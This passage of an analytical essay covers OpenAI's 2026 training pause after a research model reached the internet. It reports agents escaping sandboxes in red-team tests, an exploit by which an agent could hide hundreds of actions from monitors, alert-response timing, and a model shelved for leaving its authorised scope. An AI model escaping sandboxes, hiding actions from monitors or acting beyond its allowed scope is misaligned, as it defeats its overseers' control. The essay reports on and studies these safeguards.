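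The broadest pause began on 20 September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The lasting change was a ban on internet access during these models' training, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. In Bengio's terms, the ban reduced the models' affordances and left the rest of the training method in place.

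OpenAI used agents even while it prepared to restart training. It had teams of them try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and concluded that agents had no trivial way to escape undetected by its monitors. This supports the claim that defenders need agents, but outsiders had also found gaps in the monitoring. METR and Redwood Research described an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

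Even good monitors leave time for harm. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and its staff then have up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. Agents as fast as the Gemini ones could make about 12,000 requests in that hour.

The pauses probably slowed progress only slightly. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, a complete stop of 11 days would have reduced the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle by about 7%, compared with no pause. Including the two weeks in summer, the reduction would be about 15%. Both figures are likely too high, since OpenAI continued some research during the summer pause.

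OpenAI withheld an agent it could have sold when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But by November, Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Competitors had continued in the meantime, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon running agents in October and Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5.2 by 10 November.

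By December 2026, the pauses had delayed what Branwen predicted but had not contradicted it. He had allowed that fear of rare disasters might slow agents down, and OpenAI paused long enough to make its agents easier to contain, then resumed. Its pauses covered research and internal use, so they didn't test whether customers would accept tools instead. They count against any version of his argument in which competition leaves companies no choice, because OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs while its rivals were still releasing models. A company that refused for years to sell a profitable agent while competitors sold theirs would be much stronger evidence against him. Because the pauses were voluntary, they are also weak evidence about whether a law that bound every company would hold.
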